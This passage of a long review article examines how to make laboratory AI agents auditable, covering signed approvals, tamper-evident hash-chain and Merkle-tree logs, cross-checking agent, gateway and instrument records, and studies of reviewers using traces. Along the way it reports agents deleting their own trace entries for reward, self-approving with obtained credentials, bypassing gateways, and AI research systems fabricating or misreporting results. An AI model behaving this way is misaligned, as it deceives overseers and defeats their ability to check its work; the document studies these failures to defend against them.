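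NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), summarises the comments and invites further feedback. The centre has yet to release a draft project description. It eventually plans to build an example system from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

Laboratories may have to adapt that guide considerably. Booth and colleagues suggest use cases in office work, security and software development, none of which involves an instrument with a single login. They also leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The first version would therefore give little help to a shared facility, such as an X-ray source, where visiting groups may want to bring their own agents.

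### What an approval must bind

A delegated token shows that the agent had authority to measure, but not that anyone approved 5 µL in well A7. Documenting that approval requires a record with more detail than "C1 clicked yes at 10:09".

| Element | Approval for well A7 | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action or limits | One injection of A7, method M2 version 3, at most 5 µL | The agent could use the permission on another well |
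| What the approver saw | Saved text of the screen, with the old and new volumes | C1 could say that the screen never showed the volume |
| Time | 10:09 | Nobody could tell whether permission came before the injection |
| Expiry | 10:30, or after one injection | A forgotten approval could authorise a run next week |
| Signature | Made with C1's key over all the entries above | Anyone able to edit the database could invent or alter an approval |

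Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature or token that binds the approver's identity to the specific action, instead of a name typed into a field. Software puts the entries in a fixed order, computes their hash and signs it with the approver's key. If someone later changes 5 µL to 50 µL, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The entries should also include a number that the device service accepts only once, so that a program can't reuse a valid approval.

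Before sending a command, the device service should check the signature and then compare the command with the approval. If the approval covers an exact action, every value must match. If it sets limits, the service has to check each value against its limit and keep count of what the agent has used. It should subtract each injection from the remaining allowance before sending the command, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both use the last injection.

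The signature is reliable only if the key is protected. If the key is stored on a computer where the agent runs under the chemist's account, the agent may be able to sign its own approvals. Keeping the key on a separate device that the chemist has to touch to sign would make this much harder. It would not help if the approval screen showed 2 µL while the software signed 5 µL, so the saved text must be what the screen displayed, not a summary written afterwards.

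### One approval for a campaign or one for each action

The Toronto researchers approve a whole campaign at once, whereas the EOS agent requests approval before each change. Approving each action produces the clearest record, because every command is linked to a decision about that command. But it also interrupts the chemist twelve times for twelve routine injections, and she may stop reading the requests partway through.

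A researcher who grants a campaign approval has to think carefully once, before the work starts. She is approving actions she has not seen, so she should look for the worst run that the approval's limits would allow. For example, if an approval caps injections at 20 across a list of permitted wells but sets no limit for each well, the agent could make all 20 from the same well and use up the sample.

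NIST mentions an intermediate arrangement that model providers are working on, the approved "flight plan". The person approves a list of intended steps in advance, and a departure from the list could trigger a new request. For most laboratories a mixture seems best, with no approval for reading data, one bounded approval for routine measurements, and a separate approval for anything irreversible or outside the bounds. The twelve-sample run followed this pattern when the software rejected 5 µL and the chemist had to decide about A7 separately.

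An amendment should carry the same signature and expiry as the approval it changes, and each later command should reference the version in force when the device service checked that command. In the Toronto campaign, the raised injection limit was written straight into the campaign record, so there was no amended version of the approval for later commands to reference.

Withdrawing permission is harder to record because the withdrawal takes time to reach every component. Jones and colleagues note that a token exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one, and that cancelling the old token does not by default cancel the new one. Suppose the agent obtains a one-hour token at 10:00 and the chemist withdraws permission at 10:20. A device service that checks only the token would keep accepting commands until 11:00. If tokens lasted one minute and the server refused to issue more,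 commands would stop by 10:21. The standard's examples include tokens of both lengths.

A run may also be waiting in the instrument's queue when permission ends. The log must therefore record when the chemist withdrew permission, when the device service learned of it, and what happened to each queued or running job. If the log omits when the device service learned of the withdrawal, an investigator could conclude that the agent ignored it when the message had only arrived late.

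### Why a click does not prove review

In a post, NIST argues that too many approval requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. Its evidence is an analogy with a known attack on logins, in which an attacker with a stolen password sends the victim repeated sign-in notifications until the victim accepts one. The analogy is reasonable, since both cases involve repeated prompts and an easy way to make them stop, but NIST does not measure how often people accept agents' requests or how many bad ones they approve.

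An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether people check requests carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 10 of which are wrong. A careful chemist who catches all 10 errors approves 95% of the requests, only slightly less than the 100% approved by a chemist who reads nothing. If the agent made no mistakes in a given week, their rates would be identical. The useful figure is the share of bad requests that people reject, but measuring it requires knowing which requests were bad.

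A laboratory could test whether chemists check requests before approving them by occasionally showing them a request with an obvious fault, such as the wrong well. The device service would refuse to run these requests even if the chemist approved them. The log would have to label them as tests so that a later investigator didn't mistake them for real errors by the agent.

The log can provide weaker evidence with less effort. If it records when the screen appeared and when the chemist clicked, a two-second gap before approval of a page of settings suggests that nobody read them. A long gap proves little, because the chemist may have been away from the screen. A written reason is somewhat better evidence. "Expect a weak peak", in the approval for well A7, shows that the chemist had thought about that particular well, though people can paste the same reason into every request.

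The Model Context Protocol lets software ask the user for information during a task, and NIST warns that such a request could be used to obtain a password. The agent could then act as the user and approve its own actions in the user's name. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance. If a user discloses a credential anyway, the log should record that this happened and when, so that an investigator can treat later approvals from that account with suspicion.

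### Pseudonyms that an investigator can resolve

An audit trail this detailed also records how each person works, including how fast they approve requests and how often their experiments fail. Most readers do not need names. A colleague checking the claim about A7 needs to know that the same person asked for the measurement and raised the limit, and "C1" is enough to show this. Sharif advises identifying the person who overrides an agent by a pseudonym or role, and Jones and colleagues allow tokens to represent a pseudonymous user.

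Of the two options in Sharif's advice, a role such as "duty chemist" identifies a person only if the laboratory has kept the rota, while a pseudonym identifies one person as long as somebody keeps the list linking it to a name. The pseudonym should be random rather than a hashed email address, because anyone with the staff list could work out the address by trial, as with a hashed well number.

The list should be stored in a separate system, controlled by someone who does not manage the people on it, and kept for as long as the log. To identify the person behind a pseudonym, an investigator would state the reason and the event concerned, a second person would agree, and the system would log the lookup. Customer identity checks at suppliers of synthetic DNA are different because the supplier needs the real name before it ships anything.

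Encryption can narrow the disclosure further. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the approver's identity is part of the payload, and each event can have its own encryption key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would receive three keys and learn who approved those three actions. This protection fails if someone compels the laboratory to hand over the key for a whole batch of events, because they can then work out the key for every event in it.

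Pseudonyms will not hide much in a group of five. Colleagues know who worked on Saturday and who works on which reaction, and a single prompt that begins "Maria asked me to" can reveal an identity. Using a new pseudonym for each project would make people harder to track, but it would also hide patterns an investigator might want to see, such as one person approving every request within two seconds across six projects. A laboratory could keep one lasting pseudonym per person in the protected log and give readers outside the group copies with different pseudonyms.

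## Proofs and tests of log integrity

A logged approval or refusal is good evidence only if nobody can secretly rewrite it later. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the bound laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or replace an entry without leaving signs. A notary or manager can also stamp the pages regularly. An edit to a digital file need not leave any mark, but cryptography can replace the protection that binding and stamps give a paper notebook.

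### Hash chains

A hash chain does the job of the sewn-in pages. The logging software computes a hash for each record from the record itself and the hash before it:

```
h₁ = H(r₁ ‖ h₀)
h₂ = H(r₂ ‖ h₁)
hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)
```

Here rᵢ is record number i, hᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The first record has no predecessor, so h₀ is usually a string of zeros.

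A log might hold three records about well A7: the original approval for 2 µL, the amendment that raised the limit to 5 µL, and the command to inject 5 µL. Someone could edit the first record to make it look as if the approval had allowed 5 µL all along. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to two characters.

| Record | Hash in the file | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
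| 1. Approval, 2 µL (edited to 5 µL) | 4f | b2 |
| 2. Amendment, A7 raised to 5 µL | a1 | 7c |
| 3. Command, A7, 5 µL | c8 | 09 |

An auditor's software recomputes the first hash, gets b2 where the file has 4f, and reports a failure at record 1. If the forger replaces 4f with b2, the failure moves to record 2, because a1 was calculated using 4f. Replacing a1 with 7c moves the failure to record 3. Deleting a record or swapping two breaks the chain in the same way.

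But once the forger has replaced all three hashes, every check succeeds. The forger needs no secret, because the hash function is public, and rebuilding a long chain takes little more effort than rebuilding a short one. Nakrani (2026) measured about 39 microseconds to record each event in a chain of 100,000 using *AuditWeave*, a small logging library. At that speed, an operator could rebuild the whole chain in about four seconds.

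### Anchors and changing keys

An anchor is a copy of the latest hash, kept where the log's operator cannot change it, that can reveal whether earlier records have been rewritten. If a colleague at another university received the hash c8 at 10:30, and the hash of the same record is now 09, the chain cannot be the original. The anchor covers only the records that existed when the colleague received it, so the operator can still rewrite later ones undetected.

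Haber and Stornetta's scheme spreads the anchors among customers who have no reason to cooperate. Customers send hashes of documents to a time-stamping service, and each signed certificate includes data from the previous customer's request. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta thought the only remaining fraud was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, a later paper by Just, describes a collusion attack on the scheme and draws the lesson that secure algorithms do not guarantee a secure protocol.

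*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with an intruder who seizes the computer that holds the log. The method adds a secret key that changes with every record. The software uses the current key to compute a tag for the record's place in the hash chain, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after record 500 finds only the key for record 501. Because nobody can reverse the hash function, the intruder cannot produce valid tags for the first 500 records. A trusted second computer holds the first key, so it can recompute the others and check every tag.

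The intruder can still delete old records, but the second computer will detect the gap when it next checks the log. The method does not protect against an operator who was dishonest from the start and kept a copy of the first key. Changing keys could therefore be enough for a laboratory worried about hackers, but one that may have to prove its own honesty also needs an anchor.

### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a hash chain of a million records, a laboratory may have to produce everything that came after it. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

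With four records, the software hashes each one, giving a, b, c and d. It then hashes the pairs, e = H(a ‖ b) and f = H(c ‖ d), and computes the root, H(e ‖ f). The laboratory anchors only the root. To prove later that record 3 is in the log, it gives the auditor record 3 and two hashes, d and e. The auditor hashes the record to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the anchored root. If anyone has changed record 3, the result will differ from the anchored root.

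A proof for one record grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 records, so a proof for a log of a million records takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor does not need to see any other record. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a recorder for agents on personal computers and reports measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 records. This is the expected length, since 14 doublings cover 16,384 records.

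Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) introduced such trees to time-stamping. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted them to a growing log kept by an untrusted operator. Their design produces two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular record is in the log, as in the example above. An incremental proof compares two roots, say Monday's and Friday's, and shows that Friday's log still contains all of Monday's records unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a membership proof of 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB.

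Crosby and Wallach also insist that somebody has to ask for the proofs. An operator who knows that nobody will check a record can change it without risk. A laboratory could have software check the whole log every night. Nakrani's library would take about 1.2 seconds to check 100,000 events.

### Whom the verifier must trust

An operator can also commit fraud by keeping two versions of a log, known as a fork, and showing one to a funder and the other to a journal. Each version passes its own checks, so the funder and journal can detect the fork only if they compare roots or consult the same anchor. The choice of anchor therefore depends on who might dispute the log and whom they would believe.

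| Anchor | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage, and the device itself | It often belongs to the institution under suspicion |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority that signs the hash and the time | Both sides must accept the authority |
| Transparency log (a public, append-only Merkle tree) | The log's operator, and the people who compare its roots | Forks go unnoticed if nobody compares |
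| Public blockchain | The continued operation of the network, with no single organisation in charge | Fees, and the need to know which account is the laboratory's |

Bindschaedler and colleagues, who compared most of these options for their Agent Flight Recorder, consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A timestamp or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor. The researchers see a case for a public blockchain when the parties have not agreed on a neutral party in advance. Few university laboratories are likely to be in that position. If an agent ruins a column, write-once storage run by the IT department rather than the research group should satisfy everyone involved. A drug company and a contract laboratory in dispute over a failed batch might want an outside timestamp.

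Schneier and Kelsey point out that a write-once disc or a paper printout can prevent someone from deleting a log, whereas cryptography can only reveal the deletion. The other anchors lack this protection. Schneier and Kelsey mention an earlier investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer to provide it. A small laboratory could copy each day's final hash, 64 characters long, into a bound notebook and have a colleague from another group sign the page.

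Blockchain fees depend heavily on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues sent 100 anchors to a test network and projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100. At assumed prices, this would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower rate, anchoring the 465 tool calls in the Toronto campaign's main project room would take five anchors and cost about a cent.

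The timing of anchors is a more practical concern for a laboratory than the price. Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed one event per second, so a batch of 100 leaves records open to rewriting for less than two minutes. A laboratory agent spends most of its time waiting for instruments. In the twelve-sample example, about 200 tool calls would take two hours, and a batch of 100 would leave an hour's records open to rewriting. Anchoring at fixed time intervals, perhaps every five minutes, would be better.

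An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time, not when the recorded event happened. A laboratory could write up Monday's injection on Wednesday, date the record Monday and anchor it at once. Wednesday's anchor would not expose the false date, but the record's absence from Monday's and Tuesday's roots would. To prove that a record is no older than it appears, a laboratory must include in it something that nobody could have known earlier, as Bayer, Haber and Stornetta explain. For example, if the first record of a run includes a hash that a public network published that morning, nobody can have prepared the run's log the week before.

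### What the prototypes measured

The Flight Recorder prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. Bindschaedler and colleagues fed it synthetic events that imitated an agent reading files, querying databases, delegating work and asking for approval. They tested several versions, each adding one layer of protection, with 30 runs per version and up to 10,000 events per run.

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and uses 512 bytes per event. The paper's headline result presents these totals as added overhead, but plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection itself added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. For all 465 tool calls in Toronto, that comes to roughly 13 milliseconds and 112 KB. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds, because the software stopped after every hundredth event to build a tree and sign an anchor. In a check on 38 events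 from real coding agents, the increase was about 14 microseconds. None of the tests involved a laboratory instrument, but a chromatography run takes minutes, so even a delay a thousand times longer would be negligible there.

To test detection, the researchers tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With an anchor |
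|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms, but the hash chain missed changes to the final event. Each record holds only the hash of the one before it, so no later record could reveal a change to the last one. The Merkle tree detected these changes because the software had already stored the hashes of the whole batch.

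The 90% figure for the hash chain overstates how well it would work against a real forger. The simulated forger changed a record but evidently left the later hashes alone, since a chain with correctly rebuilt hashes would have passed. A real forger with control of the computer would rebuild them, and the chain alone would not detect the change. Each tampering result comes from a single run, though repetition would add little when the outcome follows from the mathematics.

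The researchers then planted failures in the log and searched for them, measuring precision, the share of search results that are relevant. To find the rule check on a destructive command, they searched the text for words such as "guardrail". This returned 79 entries, one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.013. A text search for delegated actions returned 13 entries, one of them relevant, for a precision of 0.077. Searches on named fields returned only the right entry each time, for a precision of 1.0.

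This result is evidence for structured records but not for hashing, because the version with named fields and no hash chain did just as well. The text searches were also crude, since an investigator who got 79 results would add another word and try again. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and knew what they had planted, so the test does not show how much time a real investigator would save.

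AuditWeave's results are similar. Nakrani recorded 10,000 events at 22.4 microseconds each, or about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. This was 93 times slower than the baseline, which only added items to a list in memory. The Flight Recorder's protection only about doubled the recording time, but mainly because its baseline was slower, so the two ratios are weak evidence of which system is more efficient. AuditWeave also detected all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and swaps, which Nakrani presents as a check that the code works as designed, not as a discovery.

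Other prototypes were slower. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second in 2009, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Zhang's recorder, which saves every event to disk and updates a tree, handled about 400 per second. Even at that rate, recording the Toronto calls would take little more than a second.

Benchmarks in this field can contain simple errors. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 log entries per second for a Merkle-tree system on small devices. An earlier audit of its code found that the test counted some tampering twice, which produced a detection accuracy above 100%. That mistake was noticeable because the figure was impossible, but double counting that raised accuracy from 80% to 95% would have been much harder to spot.

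### What proofs and benchmarks leave out

All these results concern records that uncompromised software has already written. Schneier and Kelsey observe that once an intruder controls the recording computer, it will write whatever the intruder wants. Frequent anchors limit how much earlier history is at risk, but they do not protect entries written after the intruder takes control.

A log can contain false content even without an intruder. If a pump draws in air and the instrument still reports an injection of 2 µL, the chain will preserve the wrong volume. Nakrani openly states the assumption that the library can verify what the software recorded, but not whether it was true. Similarly, Zhang's recorder checks that an agent's report of an action has the right format, but not that the action took place.

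Missing records are harder to notice than false ones because a chain links only the records that exist, so an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. Zhang claims it and tested it with 20 actions. The software recorded the 15 permitted actions and refused the other five without recording them. The test counted as a success because Zhang's definition of completeness covers only permitted actions, but the log would not show an investigator the five refused attempts.

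Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that better cryptography cannot solve this. Applied to the laboratory, the argument runs as follows:

1. In one possible history, the agent makes two injections, both approved, and logs both.
2. In another, it makes the same two injections and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log.
3. The log is identical in both histories, including every hash, signature and anchor.
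4. A rule that reads only this log must therefore give the same verdict on both.
5. "Every injection had approval" is true in the first history and false in the second, so no reliable rule can confirm it.

The claim is much easier to disprove. A single authenticated injection is enough if a complete record of approvals contains none that covers it. In Zhao's own hypothetical example, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three outgoing emails, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The gateway record does not establish who sent the fourth, since a person could have used the same account.

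Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay* by altering a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log. In 14 runs the altered harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model did not produce. The harness's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the false log had not changed since the harness wrote it. A second log, kept by separate software that carried the traffic between harness and model, exposed the falsification in all 28 runs.

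The second log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, the saved log lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

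### Comparing the agent, gateway and instrument logs

A laboratory is better placed than most users of agents, because its equipment already keeps separate logs. In the Toronto system, the device service acts as a gateway, a point that every command should pass through. Suppose that after a week the agent's log has 96 injections, the gateway's has 100 and the instrument's has 103. Matching them by event number gives these invented counts:

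| Logs that contain the injection | Number | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 94 | Normal operation |
| Gateway and instrument | 5 | The agent's software lost or omitted the record |
| Agent and gateway | 1 | The command waited in the queue and never ran |
| Agent only | 1 | The command never left the agent's computer, or the agent invented the result |
| Instrument only | 4 | A person started the run by hand, or the agent bypassed the gateway |

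The agent's log lacks nine injections and contains two that never ran, so comparing only the totals would show a net difference of seven (103 − 96). The comparison must also run in both directions to find both omissions (instrument runs missing from the agent's log) and inventions (agent entries missing from the instrument's log).

Dai and colleagues tested two-way comparison using rules they set before the runs began. It caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones, although it did find more of SWE-agent's missing calls. The tasks were programming jobs of at most seven minutes, so the rates may not apply to laboratory instruments.

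In one of their harder experiments, the researchers made the harness change failed software tests into passes before the model saw them, so the agent's log and the log of model traffic both recorded false passes. A separate record of each program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed. In a laboratory, the instrument's own data would serve the same purpose as the exit codes. If a driver injected 20 µL but reported 2 µL, the agent and gateway logs would both record 2 µL.

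Matching records by content instead of event number is risky because two 2 µL injections from well A4 look the same. If one command starts a whole plate of twelve injections, the logs need a record for each injection.

Some events may be missing from every log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) adapts a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that in another week both logs lost some records, leaving 90 injections in the gateway's log, 80 in the instrument's and 72 in both. The gateway's log contains 72 of the 80 injections in the instrument's log, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all injections, there were 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100. The two logs together contain 98 different injections (90 + 80 − 72), so about two are in neither.

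The calculation assumes that the logs lose records independently. Theodoro tested this assumption by replaying recorded agent sessions while shutting down the programs that forwarded two of the logs. A third source, the final state of the system, did not depend on those programs. On average, 7% of actions were missing from all three sources. The estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. Without the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had affected both logs.

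A wrong estimate can also look as precise as a right one. In one set of simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet was barely wider than before.

A laboratory should therefore keep the gateway and instrument logs on separate computers, so that one full disk does not stop both. It should also include a different kind of source, such as the raw data files or the volume left in each well. The laboratory does not need an estimate if the instrument has a reliable counter that numbers every injection, including those started by hand.

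### Keeping the agent out of its own trail

Comparing two logs fails if one party can edit both. Theodoro cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own traces when asked, and sometimes unprompted when doing so raised their reward. The SWE-agent case shows that ordinary design choices can also remove records without any intent to hide them.

The agent should therefore have no permission to edit or delete records. Letting it add them is also risky, since it could report an injection that never happened. The gateway should instead record each command as received. The agent can still submit its reasoning and conclusions, labelled as its own. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the agent's computer holds no keys or rules and every tool decision goes into a separate hash chain.

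Separate storage does little good if the agent can bypass the gateway. Dai and colleagues ran their agents on a closed network whose only exit was the logging software, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. In many laboratories, the obvious way to bypass the gateway is through the vendor's software, particularly where everyone shares a login. Only the device service should have the password for that login, stored on a computer that the agent cannot read.

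In a small group, one person may administer the agent, the gateway and the instrument's computer, and could alter all three logs. Records held by outsiders are more valuable in that case. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their own log exactly. Such copies can confirm what the agent requested, but a run that someone started by hand would appear only on the instrument's computer.

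## Experiments on whether traces help reviewers find errors

An unaltered log is useful only if it helps a reader find mistakes. In the twelve-sample run, the ranking alone gave no reason to doubt that A7 worked best, but the injection volumes in the trace showed that it did not. Several recent experiments test more generally whether traces help reviewers find errors. All of them use computational research, and in most the reviewer is a language model.

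### Reviewing a paper with and without its logs

In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them with little human help. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each system had to find a method for learning a hidden rule that accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes.

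In some runs the researchers had secretly reversed a fifth of the labels in the test data, so even a method that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80%. The study's preprint, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), lists two such runs in which The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The system had tested its method on a selection of the supplied data or on data it had made up, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. A reviewer needs the code or the logs to find this out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript could not detect the fabrication even if every supporting experiment were invented.

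Luo and colleagues then built a test set in which half of the projects contained a known fault. A language model had to decide whether each project had the fault, using either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time when it had the logs and code as well.

The preprint reports lower accuracy overall (51.4% and 74.0%), but breaks the results down by type of fault, with 200 projects for each:

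| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

The middle two faults rarely or never arose on their own, so the researchers planted them. To create a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. The logs and code raised accuracy by 25 to 35 percentage points for the planted faults, but by only 15 to 17 points for the two that occurred naturally. Planted faults may leave clearer marks than real ones, so the average may overstate what a reviewer would gain in ordinary work. The auditor also had written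 rules for the fault it was looking for, which a reviewer of new research would not have.

False alarms are another problem. The published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines the share of faults caught with the share of flags that are right) imply that the auditor with full records caught roughly 79% of faults and wrongly flagged roughly 16% of sound projects. If 10 papers in 100 had a given fault, the auditor would flag about 8 of the faulty papers and about 14 sound ones. Somebody would then have to check about 22 papers to find those 8, which is still much better than checking all 100.

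### The DiscoveryAgent experiments

That study always provided the logs and code together, so it cannot show what the logs add for a reviewer who already has the code. *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) comes closer to this question. The system tests one hypothesis per round through a series of queries. After every query it saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the state of the run, and it keeps successive versions of the code. Its audit agents search these records to answer a scientist's questions.

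The first experiment tested the traces with an AI auditor, GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers took 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent on classifying variable stars, and did the same for two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent. They falsified 25 claims in each set of 50, for instance by inflating a number, removing a caveat or describing a validation step that never happened, and repeated this five times with different selections. The auditor labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

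The auditor's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's traces and 0.268 with the report alone. The second score understates how well the auditor did without traces, because "uncertain" counted as a miss even though it is often the right answer when there is no evidence to consult. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67. Even so, the traces clearly let the auditor settle questions that the report left open.

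Auditors did less well with the traces of the other two systems, and their misses show why layout matters. One falsified report gave the share of stars measured through a particular colour filter as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was in another output, which the summary in the Kosmos trace pointed to. In the coding agent's trace, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning because the evidence for it was scattered across separate experiments. However, DiscoveryAgent's developers designed both the trace format and the test, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison between systems.

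The second experiment used human reviewers. The researchers had models propose 75 errors for a paper about predicting the effects of mutations on proteins. After removing the obvious ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could find in an hour, they planted the remaining 36 in the paper. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly divided into two groups, then had an hour to review the paper.

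| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Material | Paper and code | Paper, code and checkpoints |
| AI help | Forbidden | Audit agent |
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the audit group had both the checkpoints and an AI assistant, while the code group had neither. An ordinary coding agent without the checkpoints might have helped reviewers nearly as much, and the checkpoints without an assistant might not have helped at all. Separating the two effects would take four groups, one for each combination of checkpoints and assistant, with more than four people in each.

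The audit group also missed most of the errors. Even if no two of its four members found the same one, together they missed at least 22 of the 36. The group's 19 unmatched findings could be false alarms or real flaws in the original paper, and the scoring does not distinguish between the two. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

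### How often papers disagree with their logs

These experiments used planted or selected faults, so they do not show how often a reviewer of real work would find one. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate for papers written entirely by agents. Current and former scientists at US national laboratories suggested 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, and nine agents attempted each one. The agents were told in advance that every number in the paper had to trace to a log entry.

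Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check. In 90, the description did not match the code; in 85, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. The check applied about 18 criteria to each paper, and a paper failed if it missed any one of them. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed 98% of the criteria, but four of its 15 papers still failed.

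Lee and colleagues always gave the judge the logs, so their study does not measure what a reviewer without them would have missed. It does show how much there was to find. It also shows that required files or records, including plans written before the experiments and logs of individual training runs, were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In the twelve-sample run, an equivalent error would be reporting A4's peak area as A7's. Searching the log for the number would not catch this error, and in the researchers' data such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

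Their alternative is a checker with fixed rules and no language model. It works in four steps:

1. Extract each number from the paper, with the words around it or the labels of its table row and column.
2. Find every entry in the result files that rounds to that number.
3. Score each entry by how many words its labels share with the passage in the paper.
4. Repeat the scoring with up to ten slightly different numbers, and certify the original only if its score passes a set threshold and beats the score of every one of these decoys.

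The checker ignores the agent's own prose, because a sentence stating a result is not evidence for that result. During development, the researchers found that the checker was treating a copy of the paper as a source, and they corrected this. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked. But the checker could certify only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. A number that fails the check should therefore be sent to a person, and the failure should not count as evidence of misconduct.

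### Too much for a person to read

The agents in Lee and colleagues' study worked for an average of about 14 hours per paper. One agent, Kimi-K3, typically recorded more than 4,400 steps. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each step would need 12 hours for a single paper, and ten seconds is too short to understand a code change. The AI judge took about 28 minutes per paper.

AI reviewers also open files that human reviewers leave unopened. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One thought the human reviewers were very good, and better than the AI at everything except checking the code. Another described a problem that an AI reviewer found in the code and that nobody could have found from the manuscript.

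A model can also review a trace without reading all of it. DiscoveryAgent's auditor starts from an overview of the rounds, picks a query and opens only the records behind it. This works well if the records have clear labels and links, as the searches on named fields in the Flight Recorder tests also suggest. It works less well if the trace contains several versions of a result. In the coding agent's trace, auditors sometimes compared a claim with figures from the wrong version of a model, and so accepted an inflated score.

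The reviewer still has to decide what to ask. The economist and the biologist who worked with DiscoveryAgent used audit agents to reproduce particular results. The biologist's work exposed a mistake that a general check could easily miss: the system had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" counted as related. The log was accurate and the code ran correctly, but seeing that the grouping made no sense took some knowledge of biology.

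### Whether an auditing model repeats the same mistakes

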